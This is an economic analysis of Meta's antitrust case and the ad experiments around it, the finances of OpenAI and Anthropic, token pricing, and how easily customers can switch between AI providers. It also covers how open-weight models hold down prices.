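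**Fewer posts from friends.** Americans now spend 17% of their time on Facebook and 7% of their time on Instagram looking at content from friends. Users tell Meta that they want more of it. But when Facebook showed some people 20% more posts from friends and others 20% fewer, neither group's time on Facebook changed much. By contrast, Instagram users with access to Reels, short videos from strangers, spent almost 50% more time on Instagram than a control group without access. Meta's documents also suggested that friends were posting less.

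Boasberg found it "impossible to believe" that people would prefer the apps of ten years ago. He may be right, but two of his arguments are open to question.

He reasoned that Meta would have shown today's number of ads years ago if that had been profitable, so the increase must mean that ads now bother people less. That follows only if Meta was already showing as many ads as users would tolerate. A company using penetration pricing shows fewer ads while it grows and more later, even if the ads never improve. Mehta's Google opinion allows for this, citing an earlier ruling that a monopolist may charge less than would maximise its short-term profit.

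He also treated time spent as a guide to what people want. Allcott and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks. The participants reported being slightly happier, and used Facebook less once they were free to return. Their earlier hours on Facebook were evidently not a very good guide to what was best for them.

Senator Amy Klobuchar, who has proposed tougher competition laws for technology companies, said the ruling showed that "our laws are not keeping pace with advances in technology", according to MediaPost's *Meta Defeats Antitrust Suit Over Instagram, WhatsApp Acquisitions*. MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026) reports that the FTC has asked an appeals court to reinstate the case. Meta responds that it competes with TikTok, citing the small share of posts in users' feeds that now come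 from friends, which is less than 15% on Facebook and 5% on Instagram, according to MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026). Somebody who joined Facebook to keep up with friends might see these figures as evidence that the service has got worse.

Some users have sued over data instead of ads. They claim that Facebook's monopoly let it take their personal data without paying them, and they too have asked an appeals court to revive their case (MediaPost, *Meta Users Press Appeals Court To Reinstate Monopoly Claims*, 2026).

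### Nine years without ads

Since 2013 Facebook has shown no ads to a randomly chosen 0.5% of its users. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2024) used this group to measure how much ads reduce the value people get from Facebook. They recruited 53,166 users, some from the group without ads and some from everyone else, and offered them money to give up Facebook for a month. Some of the offers were real, which gave people a reason to answer honestly.

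The typical user wanted about $32 to go without Facebook for a month, with no significant difference between users who saw ads and users who didn't. If ads had lowered the typical value of Facebook by more than about $3.18 a month, or 10%, the experiment would probably have detected it. So either ads bother people very little, or the ads are useful enough to make up for most of the annoyance.

This experiment is better evidence than a survey or a count of ads, because the people who saw ads were chosen at random. Several of the researchers worked for Meta, but only Meta could have run the experiment.

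The result doesn't rule out a loss that matters in total. If each of Facebook's 240 million American users lost $3 a month, the total would be almost $9 billion a year. The result also leaves out people whom the ads had already driven away, though the small effect on time spent suggests there weren't many.

The larger limitation is that both groups used the same Facebook. The company designed it to hold people's attention so that it could sell ads, and collected data on them for the same reason. Removing the ads from a person's screen doesn't show what Facebook would have been like if it had never depended on advertising. Brin and Page had in mind this kind of bias, in which dependence on advertising shapes the product itself.

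### Why the courts reached different findings

The two judges disagreed less about free services than the outcomes of their cases suggest. Neither found that the service had become worse for people who used it for free. Mehta called Google the best search engine available and set aside the evidence on privacy. He did find, with proof from Google's own documents, that it had overcharged its paying advertisers. The FTC brought its case against Meta on behalf of users, who have never paid for the service.

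The judges also approached the questions in a different order. Google didn't dispute that it had 89% of the search market, so Mehta could establish a monopoly first and then ask what advertisers would have paid in a competitive market. Boasberg thought Meta competed with TikTok and YouTube, so he never found a monopoly. He left open "the possibility that while Meta's apps have improved, they are still worse" than they would be with more competition. But he thought this was hard to prove directly against an "unknown counterfactual", and said the argument belonged to a later stage that the FTC hadn't reached.

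That makes a decline in quality hard to use as evidence. A court will readily compare a free app with its earlier versions, and most apps that have had billions of dollars spent on them will show no decline. The court will compare the app with what a more competitive market would have produced only after someone has proved a monopoly by other means.

Meta shows fewer ads on Reels, where it competes with TikTok, than on posts from friends. Nobody in the Meta case disputed this, and it may be the best clue to what competition would do. Boasberg saw it as a reason to doubt that Meta was forcing Reels on unwilling users, since Reels earned Meta less money. The FTC attributed the difference to competition, but companies also tend to show fewer ads while a new product is growing. If that is the explanation, the number of ads on Reels should keep rising even if TikTok remains as strong a rival as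 it is now.

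## Are AI services sold below cost?

The sceptical argument about AI starts from the claim that investors are paying for part of what users receive, as they once did for Uber's riders. Whether that is true depends on which costs we count:

- Does the money from paying customers cover the computing they use?
- Does it also cover the computing that free users use?
- Does it also cover research, including training the next model?

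Suppose a chatbot company takes in $100 from paying customers. It spends $40 answering their requests, $30 answering free users' requests and $90 on research. It makes $60 on its paying customers and has $30 left after serving free users, but it loses $60 once research is included. A critic can truthfully say that the company is spending investors' money, and its chief executive can truthfully say that it makes money on its customers.

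Running a trained model to answer requests is called *inference*. If revenue doesn't cover the cost of inference, every new customer adds to the loss. But if revenue covers everything except research, growth can eliminate the loss, because a model costs the same to train whether a thousand people use it or a billion. For dominant companies, EU law on predatory pricing uses a similar threshold, average variable cost, which for a chatbot is mostly the cost of inference.

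### OpenAI's accounts for 2025

OpenAI's audited accounts became public through Zitron, in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, and the Financial Times verified them. In billions of dollars:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 |
| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 7.50 |
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 |
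| General and administrative | 0.91 | 1.57 |
| Operating loss | 8.78 | 20.92 |

*Gross margin* is the share of revenue left after paying the direct cost of serving customers. OpenAI's rose from 28% to 43%, which left it $5.57 billion in 2025 before research and other spending. It spent more than three times that on research. In total, it spent $2.60 for every dollar of revenue.

OpenAI's net loss for the year was larger, at $38.5 billion, but that figure includes an accounting charge for the rising value of investors' rights to convert their money into shares. The operating loss is a better guide to whether users pay enough to cover the company's costs.

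### Where are the free users in these accounts?

ChatGPT had around 900 million weekly users by December 2025, and most of them paid nothing. The financial accounts Zitron describes have no separate line for these non-paying users.

*Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) cites press reports that OpenAI spent over $8 billion on inference in 2025, including about $4.5 billion to serve paying users. That leaves roughly $4 billion for free users. Sevilla and his co-authors, who work with Epoch AI, a research group that has commercial relationships with OpenAI and Anthropic, suspect that OpenAI records at least some of the $4 billion under sales and marketing, since the free chatbot is its main advertisement. Reported sales and marketing spending rose from $300 million in all of 2024 to $2 billion in the first half of 2025, an increase that would be hard to explain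 by conventional advertising and sales staff.

The audited accounts fit this theory in one respect. Microsoft reportedly receives about 20% of OpenAI's revenue, or $2.6 billion for the year, and companies normally count such payments as a cost of revenue. Those payments plus $4.5 billion of inference for paying users total $7.1 billion, close to the $7.5 billion cost of revenue in the accounts. The $7.5 billion would then be too small to include another $4 billion.

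But OpenAI paid Microsoft only $527 million under sales and marketing. Microsoft is OpenAI's largest supplier of computing and received about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. If sales and marketing includes $4 billion of inference, most of it ran on other suppliers' computers, which would be odd. So we can only guess where OpenAI records the cost of serving free users.

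OpenAI's customers paid for roughly all of its inference in 2025, including free users', and its investors paid for research. This holds whether or not cost of revenue includes free users. If it does, OpenAI had $5.57 billion left after serving everybody. If it doesn't, and free users cost another $4 billion, OpenAI had $1.57 billion left. Even if all sales and marketing spending went on free users, revenue fell short by only $160 million. These figures assume that OpenAI didn't record free users' computing as research.

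### Does each model pay for itself?

Sam Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, have suggested that each model earns back what it cost to develop, and that the losses come from building the next one. Suppose a company spends $1 billion developing a model. The next year, the model earns $2 billion after inference costs, and the company spends $4 billion developing a successor. The company reports a $2 billion loss that year, even though its first model earned twice what it cost to develop. If later models do as well, the company can keep reporting losses for as long as its research budget keeps growing this fast, and will be very profitable when that growth stops.

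Sevilla and his co-authors tested this on GPT-5, which was OpenAI's leading model from August to December 2025. OpenAI's accounts don't separate one model from another, so they estimated figures for everything the company sold in those four months:

- OpenAI took in about $6 billion.
- Inference cost about $4 billion, including inference for free users. That left a gross margin of about 30%, with a plausible range of 25–45%.
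- Staff, marketing and administration used up nearly all of the remaining $2 billion, and Microsoft's share of revenue probably turned what was left into a loss.
- In the four months before GPT-5's launch, OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research.

So even if we ignore staff and marketing, GPT-5 earned back only about two fifths of the cost of that research. The shortfall may have been larger, because Sevilla and colleagues assumed OpenAI spent $15 billion on research in 2025, but the audited figure is $19.18 billion.

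They admit that the four months are arbitrary, since some of the work behind GPT-5 began earlier and some will also be useful for GPT-6. A longer life for GPT-5 would have helped too, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three months.

The best reason to treat training as a cost of supplying the service, rather than as an optional investment, is that models have short commercial lives. *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026) reports that models released in the six months before September 2026 brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. A company that stopped training to profit from its existing models might soon lose its margins.

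### Anthropic's figures for 2026

Anthropic took in $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026. It spent $2.4 billion serving customers, according to *Anthropic is on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). That is a gross margin of 85%, the figure in Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. That cost had grown by 135% in a year while revenue grew fourteenfold, so a year earlier it must have taken about 88 cents of every dollar of revenue.

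Press accounts differ on the rest of the computing. Kahn adds $9.7 billion of computing for research, for a total of $12.1 billion. But the filing gives only $8.945 billion for all computing and infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The smaller total is more credible because it matches later figures in Sacra's *Anthropic*, which puts computing at $18.808 billion for nine months and $9.863 billion for the third quarter, a difference of $8.945 billion. The $9.7 billion may be Anthropic's whole research budget, including salaries. In that case, about $6.5 billion of computing went on training, experiments and anything else the company doesn't count as serving customers, possibly including service to free users.

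We can answer two of the three questions without knowing the split. All of Anthropic's computing, including training, cost 55 cents for each dollar of revenue in that half-year, so revenue more than covered inference for paying and free users together.

Anthropic made an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of the year, despite a profit of $974 million in the second quarter. Discounted computing may have raised that profit. The newsletter Analytics Drift reports that, according to a SpaceX filing, Anthropic paid a reduced rate in May and June for computing that costs $1.25 billion a month at full price.

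Anthropic lost $567 million on revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter. In a passage quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), the company blamed $5 billion of spending on computing under short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than long-term ones, and a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations to charity. Without the donation charge, it would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion. Anthropic prefers an "adjusted" margin of 15%, but that also leaves out the shares it gives its staff, which are a real cost to the other shareholders.

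Over the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic spent about $1.04 for every dollar it took in. OpenAI's figure of $2.60 is from 2025, when Anthropic's was also much higher. In the first half of that year, Anthropic had an operating loss of $2.1 billion on revenue of $1.16 billion, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, so it was spending about $2.80 per dollar. OpenAI's ratio may also have changed since 2025.

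Computing alone cost Anthropic $2.51 per dollar of revenue in early 2025, 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026 and 58 cents in the third. Anthropic's computing bill grew over this period, but its revenue grew much faster. WeWork, by contrast, had to rent more floor space for every new group of members. The third-quarter increase suggests a limit, though, because a company that outgrows its long-term contracts has to pay more to rent computing at short notice.

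Anthropic has signed contracts for about $895 billion of future spending, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. Of this, $69.8 billion is due in the year from October 2026. A year of revenue at the third quarter's rate would total $67.8 billion. The company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, so it isn't about to run out of money, but it has to keep growing quickly. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, examined seven of the contracts, worth $630 billion, and found that Anthropic can't cancel 70% of that amount. If Anthropic raises its prices in a few years, these commitments are more likely to be the reason than any discount it gave in 2025.

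### Does every query lose money?

On average, AI companies do not lose money on paid queries, although people often say they lose money on every query. Anthropic's computing cost about half as much as its revenue, and it would have cost more than its revenue if the company lost money on every query. A free query with no advertiser paying for it does lose whatever it costs to answer.

The claim is more plausible for people who pay a flat fee and use the service all day. AI companies measure and bill use in *tokens*, units of text roughly the length of a short word or part of one. A $200 monthly subscription can cover up to $14,000 worth of tokens at list prices. If supplying those tokens cost the company as much as their list price, it would lose up to $13,800 a month on such a customer.

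The list price is what the company charges other customers, not what the tokens cost to produce. If Anthropic spends 15 cents on serving for each dollar of revenue, $14,000 of use at list price costs it about $2,100, and it loses $1,900 after the customer's $200 payment. At OpenAI's 2025 average of 57 cents, the cost would be about $8,000 and the loss $7,800. Both estimates are probably too high, because average revenue includes discounted sales, so a dollar of use at the full list price should cost less than the average to serve.

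Few subscribers use the maximum. Suppose a company has 100 subscribers who each pay $200. Two of them use $14,000 worth of tokens each at list prices, and the other 98 use $500 worth each. The company has sold $77,000 worth of tokens for $20,000. If a dollar's worth of tokens costs 15 cents to produce, the total cost is $11,550 and the plan makes money. At 57 cents, it would lose about $24,000. Whether the plan is profitable therefore depends on the cost of producing tokens, which price lists don't include.

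Anthropic's figures suggest that its subscribers, as a group, pay more than it costs to serve them. Subscriptions brought in about $3.2 billion in the first half of 2026, while Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving all its customers. If that $2.4 billion includes all the computing that subscribers used, subscription revenue would have covered the cost of serving them even if none of the money had been spent on business customers.

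The cost of one more request also depends on how busy the computers are, as PitchBook's *Anthropic is winning on value not price* (2026) explains. To produce each token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, which is slow and expensive, so companies answer many requests with one reading. A subscriber who works at three in the morning, when demand is low, may cost almost nothing to serve. When the machines are full, the same subscriber takes up computing that another customer would have bought at list price, or forces the company to rent more at short notice. PitchBook adds that a price sheet doesn't show whether a price cut comes from better economics or from a subsidy.

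### Cheaper tokens and bigger bills

Token prices have both risen and fallen. The table shows what companies charged programmers for a million tokens of output in autumn 2026. The OpenAI prices come from *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) and the Anthropic ones from Sacra.

| Model | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | $60 |
| OpenAI o3 | $8 |
| OpenAI GPT-4o | $10 |
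| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | $30 |
| Anthropic Opus 5.5 | $20 |
| Anthropic Fable 5.1 | $50 |

The o3 model is newer and better than o1 but costs 87% less. Anthropic's Opus 5 costs 25% more than the newer Opus 5.5, according to *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (2026). So the price of a given level of ability has been falling. But people who always want the best model may not have saved anything, since GPT-5.5 costs three times as much as GPT-4o and Fable 5.1 costs more than twice as much as Opus 5.5.

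Price cuts became common in 2026. Sacra describes OpenAI as cutting its prices aggressively to win programmers from Anthropic. Anthropic estimated that cheaper new models and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, takes this as a hint of pressure from competitors. That was only about 3.5% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, but a company confident that its customers could not leave would have had little reason to give it up.

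Many customers nevertheless pay more than before, because they use far more tokens. A chatbot writes a few hundred words to answer a question, while an agent fixing a program may take dozens of steps, rereading the earlier ones each time. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reported in June that business customers were pushing back against the cost. An AI consultant told Axios about a client who had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month.

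Users pay for the reasoning that some models do before answering. Moon (2026), in *The Price of Thinking*, gave Anthropic's Sonnet 5 thirty problems from a mathematics competition, five times each, with the reasoning effort set to high and again with the setting left out. Each call cost about a cent more on high, and the cost per correct answer rose from 7.7 to 8.7 cents, although the price per token was the same. Extra reasoning is sometimes well worth the money. In the robot-control tests of *On Agentic Manipulation Policies*, spending about 90 cents more per attempt raised the success rate of Opus 5.5 by 14.6 percentage points. Gemini 4 Argon, which already succeeded at most tasks, gained only 2.3 points for an extra $1.30.

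A model with a lower list price can therefore cost more to use. For example, a model that charges $2 per million tokens and uses 50,000 tokens on a task would cost 10 cents, while one that charges $10 per million and uses 6,000 would cost 6 cents. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) specifies that "lower-priced" refers to a model's token rates, not its cost per solved task. Falling token prices are evidence of falling costs, but customers can't predict what they will pay from token prices alone.

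### From flat fees to meters

Flat fees suited chatbots because a person can type only so many questions a day. Coding agents can work unattended for hours, so a few heavy users can cost a company more than all the light ones. Companies have responded by limiting how much use a subscription includes and charging by the token beyond that. In June 2025, for example, the coding tool Cursor replaced its monthly allowance of requests with one measured in dollars of use. Anthropic's self-service plan for large organisations starts at $20 a month per person, not including tokens. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic earned 79% of its revenue from usage charges and 21% from subscriptions.

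The change raises the price for heavy users but may benefit light users, who were paying for the heavy ones under a flat fee. Companies can also tighten limits without changing the fee. In March 2026 some users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, complained of using up a five-hour allowance in under 90 minutes, according to UncoverAlpha's *The Era of Subsidized AI Model Usage is Over*. A subscriber who pays the same $200 for fewer hours of work faces a higher quality-adjusted price, much like a Facebook user who sees more ads.

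UncoverAlpha argued that price increases on the most advanced models were inevitable because companies lacked the computing capacity to meet demand. That was half right, as the new top models do cost more than the old ones. But the next version of Opus was cheaper, and the shortage reduced Anthropic's margins as well as its customers' usage allowances.

### Which users are getting a subsidy?

On the figures above, the subsidies are smaller and more uneven than critics usually suppose.

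| Users | Subsidy towards the computing they use |
|---|---|
| Businesses that pay by the token | None on average |
| Anthropic's subscribers as a group | Probably none |
| The heaviest users of a $200 plan | Perhaps $1,900–7,800 a month each |
| Free users of ChatGPT in 2025 | About $4 billion, or roughly $5 each |

The estimate for the heaviest users is the least reliable, because it applies company-wide averages to unusual customers. The estimate for free users excludes any later advertising revenue.

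Other customers, rather than investors, may pay for these subsidies. OpenAI's paying customers brought in enough in 2025 to cover its free users, just as subscribers who rarely use Claude Code help pay for those who use it heavily. Investors paid for better models. OpenAI's operating loss was $1.60 for each dollar that customers paid, so it would have needed to charge the same customers 2.6 times as much to break even. Anthropic would have needed to charge only about 4% more in 2026.

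If investors stopped funding AI companies, the effect on users would therefore differ from the effect on Uber's riders, whose fares investors had directly subsidized. Without investors' money, OpenAI could still have answered questions in 2025 at the prices it was charging, but it couldn't have afforded nearly as much research. Its users might have noticed new models arriving more slowly before they saw prices rise.

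## Can AI companies lock their users in?

AI companies will need far more revenue to cover the spending they have committed to. They could try to get it by charging existing customers more or cutting their allowances, but only customers who find it hard to leave would accept that. Someone who asks a free chatbot for recipes can switch to another in seconds, while an insurer whose claims department runs on one company's agents might need months to switch.

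### What a chatbot remembers

A chatbot that saves details about its user becomes more useful over time, while a rival has to start without them. If the user needed three hours to explain everything to a rival and valued an hour at $20, the switching cost would be $60. In the earlier two-year example, a switching cost of $60 allowed a company to charge $5 a month more than its rivals for a year.

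*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) lists chat history first among the switching costs that protect American AI companies, because a user's history and the personalisation built on it are hard to move to another service. This is plausible, but researchers have hardly measured the effect. The best data on switching come from programmers who send requests directly to models, which don't remember earlier conversations unless the programmer supplies them. ChatGPT began drawing on all of a user's past conversations only in April 2025, so it is too early to know how many people will stay because of it.

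### Agents, tools and staff habits

An agent can do more for a firm if it can read the firm's files and operate its software. Somebody has to build those connections, and different suppliers require programs to describe tools to their models in different ways. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) therefore predicts that suppliers will make less of their money from tokens, which are becoming a commodity, and more from the connections and stored material.

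The Model Context Protocol, a shared standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 and its rivals adopted, removes some of the work of switching suppliers. A firm can connect its calendar or database once and use that connection with several companies' models. But *Token Economics for LLM Agents* points out that each supplier still handles logins, model choice and the user interface in its own way.

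*The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) argues that many large firms effectively depend on one supplier, even though several exist, because they have built their products around one AI model's features. The paper assumes this in its mathematical model and does not measure it. It also acknowledges that firms increasingly use routing software, which can send a request to any of several suppliers, and that this makes them less dependent on any one supplier.

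Staff get used to a model too, learning which instructions work and which mistakes to look for. Some of that knowledge is useless with a different model. Open-weight models could create the same attachment. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) suggests that regulators should ask whether experience with a model makes it cheaper to adopt other companies' models or only later ones from the same family.

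Customers' habits haven't given older software companies much protection from AI companies. Microsoft, Amazon, Figma and Workday have been offering discounts on their AI products as customers become choosier, according to The Information's *Software Firms Discount AI to Keep Customers From Anthropic, OpenAI*. Many of Microsoft's customers have used its software for decades, and the company would have less reason to offer discounts if familiarity were enough to keep them.

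### Long contracts

Contracts can keep a customer who has no other reason to stay. For example, a firm that needs $1 million worth of tokens a year at list prices might sign a three-year contract at 20% off and promise to spend at least $800,000 a year. If, a year later, a rival offers equally good service for $500,000 a year, moving would save the firm $300,000 a year were it free to leave. But because it would still owe the $800,000, moving would add $500,000 to its annual bill.

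Most of Anthropic's business doesn't work like this yet. According to Kahn's account of the filing, much of its revenue lacks long-term commitments, and its contracts let customers reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic has been trying to move large customers to multi-year contracts that they can't cancel, with minimum spending in return for cheaper tokens. In June 2026, customers had contracted for about $10.8 billion of services that Anthropic had yet to deliver, which is less than two months of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Anthropic has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to its suppliers, so it is far more tied to them than its customers are to it.

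Contracts are the best-documented source of lock-in, and the easiest for customers to anticipate. The discount customers get for signing compensates them, at least in part, for giving up the right to leave. Anthropic's interest in such contracts is also evidence that it doesn't think its customers are already locked in.

### Default placement

Companies that own phones, operating systems or office software can put their own assistants where people will find them first. *Imposing AI* (Beignon, Thibault and Maudet, 2025) collects 90 examples from 53 apps. Google's Gemini comes with every Samsung Galaxy S25 phone and opens when the owner holds down the power button. WhatsApp's search bar, originally for finding contacts and messages, now also leads to Meta's assistant. Snapchat keeps its assistant at the top of the list of conversations, and users can't remove it.

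Beignon and colleagues gathered examples from their own apps, friends and colleagues, and social media, so the collection isn't representative. It also shows how companies place their assistants, but not whether people use them. The best evidence that defaults matter in AI still comes from search, where Google has paid billions of dollars a year for default placement.

Gemini has grown quickly, and defaults may have helped, but so may better models. Placement clearly isn't enough by itself. ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek accounted for nearly 90% of the time people spent in assistant apps in early 2026, according to Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026* (2026). That leaves about a tenth for everyone else, including Microsoft and Meta, which can put an assistant in front of billions of people. (Time spent with an assistant inside Word or WhatsApp wouldn't show up in that figure.)

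### Network effects

A chatbot is useful even if nobody else uses it, so the network effect that kept people on Facebook is mostly missing. It could still develop indirectly, because more users give a company more data for improving its models and attract outside developers and advertisers.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, predict a different kind of network effect. They expect AI output to become cheap and interchangeable, while assurance that it is correct stays scarce. A company whose agents had handled ten million insurance claims would know how often the agents made mistakes, so it could offer a guarantee that a newcomer couldn't price. More customers would improve its records, which would attract still more customers. This forecast comes from a theoretical model, and the evidence for network effects in AI is weaker than for the other sources of lock-in.

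### Do programmers and firms switch?

The most detailed evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers can use hundreds of models through one account and switch between them by editing one line of code.

Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, studied daily use of models on OpenRouter from January to April 2025. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of the previous Sonnet fell, but use of competing models didn't visibly change. Customers seemed to be moving from one Claude to the next, even though Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released a month later, cost less than half as much per input token and scored higher on a programming test (72.9% against 60.4%). Fradkin couldn't tell whether people stayed because Claude was better in ways the test missed, because they trusted the brand, or because their coding tools worked best with it. Popular apps used a mix of models, though,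 so most of these customers already had access to an alternative.

A longer study, *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026), found much less loyalty. It followed 176 versions of models on OpenRouter between 2024 and 2026. A leading model's share of revenue halved within twelve weeks of its launch period and fell by 96% in a year. Newer models from other companies took about four fifths of what it lost, or about two thirds under a different definition of a leading model. The losses happened inside each app, so the same apps were changing models.

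How quickly a leading model lost share depended on the job. In programming, a leading model lost half its share in nine weeks. In role-play it took seven months, and in translation the share didn't decline at all. This is more likely because last year's model already translates well enough than because translators are more locked in than programmers. Programmers have far more code and tools to adapt when they switch.

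These results come from the customers who find it easiest to leave. As Zhang and colleagues point out, large firms with negotiated contracts are missing from OpenRouter, and firms that have tested a model inside their own systems probably switch more slowly.

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) uses data from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, to show that the share of firms using more than one model in a given month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to 50% in mid-2025. But most of these firms still used one model for over 90% of their usage. Demirer and colleagues take this as a sign that firms are experimenting, rather than relying on several models for different tasks.

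Users who rely mostly on one provider aren't necessarily locked in. A driver who takes 90% of trips on Uber but keeps Lyft on the same phone can still leave easily, and a firm that has tried a second model knows roughly what moving would involve. Anthropic, Google and xAI each held the largest share on OpenRouter at some point in 2025.

Customers' response to price is harder to interpret. *State of AI* (2026) compared models on OpenRouter and found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5–0.7% more use. Lock-in could explain this, but so could customers' willingness to pay more for better models. Demirer and colleagues addressed this problem by comparing different companies' prices for running the same model. In that comparison, a 10% lower price was associated with slightly more than 10% more use. The difference suggests that quality explains a good deal of customers' apparent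 loyalty to expensive models.

Businesses also switch outside OpenRouter. Ramp, which provides company credit cards, sees the spending of more than 70,000 American firms. Anthropic passed OpenAI in Ramp's figures for the first time in May 2026, by 41% to 39%, according to *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic's lead had grown to about four percentage points by July, but OpenAI was then growing faster. Ramp's customers are disproportionately technology firms, and many large corporations don't use it. By October, OpenAI's price cuts were winning over software engineers, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing reveals where OpenAI could have the upper hand* (Forlini, 2026).

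This rivalry may be partly due to the market's fast growth. Companies have to offer good terms to win new customers, but once there are few left to win, they can earn more from the customers they already have. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that AI spending by Ramp's customers rose by only 1.65% in October, which would be about 22% over a year. By comparison, Anthropic's revenue had grown fourteenfold in the year to mid-2026. If companies keep discounting while growth stays this slow, that will be better evidence against lock-in than any price cut so far.

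### Are people leaving ChatGPT?

Most members of the public have never heard of OpenRouter. For them the evidence comes from surveys and estimates of market share, and the estimates disagree:

| What the estimate counts | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly users, end of May 2026 | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% |
| Website traffic, reported in October 2026 | 56.4% | – | – |
| Website and app sessions, September 2026 | 81% | under 10% | under 10% |

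The monthly figures come from Sensor Tower, as reported in Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026). The website figure comes from Qué!'s *El mapa de la IA cambia en un año* (2026), and the session data from EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026).

ChatGPT's widely reported fall below a 50% share doesn't mean that half its users left. ChatGPT had over 1.1 billion monthly users in May, Gemini 662 million and Claude 245 million. Those numbers match the reported percentages only if the total is about 2.4 billion, which seems to be the sum of every service's users. Someone who uses two chatbots would then be counted twice. If 100 people all use ChatGPT and 50 of them also start using Gemini, ChatGPT's share falls from 100% to 67% without anyone leaving.

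Judging by sessions, people use ChatGPT much more than Gemini. ChatGPT had 61 billion sessions in September, or roughly 55 for each monthly user, while Gemini had fewer than 7.6 billion, or at most about a dozen each. These averages are rough because they combine different firms' estimates from different months, and the user counts are uncertain. For example, Google claimed 750 million monthly users for Gemini in February, according to Fortune (2026), which is more than Sensor Tower's estimate for May.

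People therefore seem to behave much as firms do, trying several services but relying mainly on one. In the small survey behind *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), 170 chatbot users had used an average of 2.83 services each, and only 17.6% had used just one. Of the 21 who had switched to Gemini, 18 had previously relied on ChatGPT. *Beyond Benchmarks* interprets the widespread use of several chatbots as a sign of low switching costs. That is probably right for now, but someone who tries Gemini once a fortnight may still find it hard to give up ChatGPT, which may hold years of their conversations.

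### How open-weight models limit prices

Customers who use an open-weight model through one company can switch to another that hosts the same model if the first raises its price. Demirer and colleagues found more than 20 companies offering some of these models. The number of companies that run models for others rose from 27 in early 2025 to 90 late that year. No company can withdraw an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

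Open-weight models also cost about 90% less than closed models of similar measured ability, according to Demirer and colleagues. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* describes a study of OpenRouter from May to September 2025, in which the average price per million tokens was $0.23 for open models and $1.86 for closed ones. The study found that open models performed about 90% as well as closed models, yet closed models processed around 80% of the tokens. It estimated that moving more work to open models would be worth about $25 billion a year to the world economy.

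Sceptics could cite this as proof of lock-in, since customers are ignoring a bargain. But a slightly worse model can be a bad bargain when mistakes are expensive. Here is an invented example in which a closed model fails at 10% of jobs and an open one, which charges $1 a job, fails at 20%:

| Job | Cost of putting a failure right | Most the closed model can charge | Most it can charge if the open model fails at 30% |
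|---|---|---|---|
| Describing a product | $5 | $1.50 | $2 |
| Fixing a program | $100 | $11 | $21 |

For the program, the open model costs $1 plus an average of $20 for failures, or $21 in total. The closed model's failures cost $10 on average, so its owner can charge up to $11 before the customer would save money by switching. The owner could charge $8, eight times the open model's price, and keep every such customer, but at $12 customers would start to leave.

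The open model limits the closed model's price even if no programmer uses the open one. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* makes the same argument, that open-weight models restrain prices because users can credibly threaten to switch to them, so a small market share doesn't show that they have little effect. But the limit is much tighter for cheap jobs than for important ones. Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* reaches a similar conclusion from a formal model. In that analysis, people who value AI least take the cheap open model, those who value it most stay with the expensive closed one, and the closed company cuts its prices for people in between.

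Zhang and colleagues found that the quality-adjusted price of using a model on OpenRouter fell by about 70% a year, so ability that cost $10 one year cost about $3 the next. This happened mostly because companies released better models, since they seldom changed the price of existing ones. It's hard to know how much competition from open-weight models contributed, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were also competing with each other.

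### What would loosen the limit?

The last column of the table shows what happens when customers lose the best open model and must use a worse one. The company selling the closed model can then charge almost twice as much to fix a program, without improving anything.

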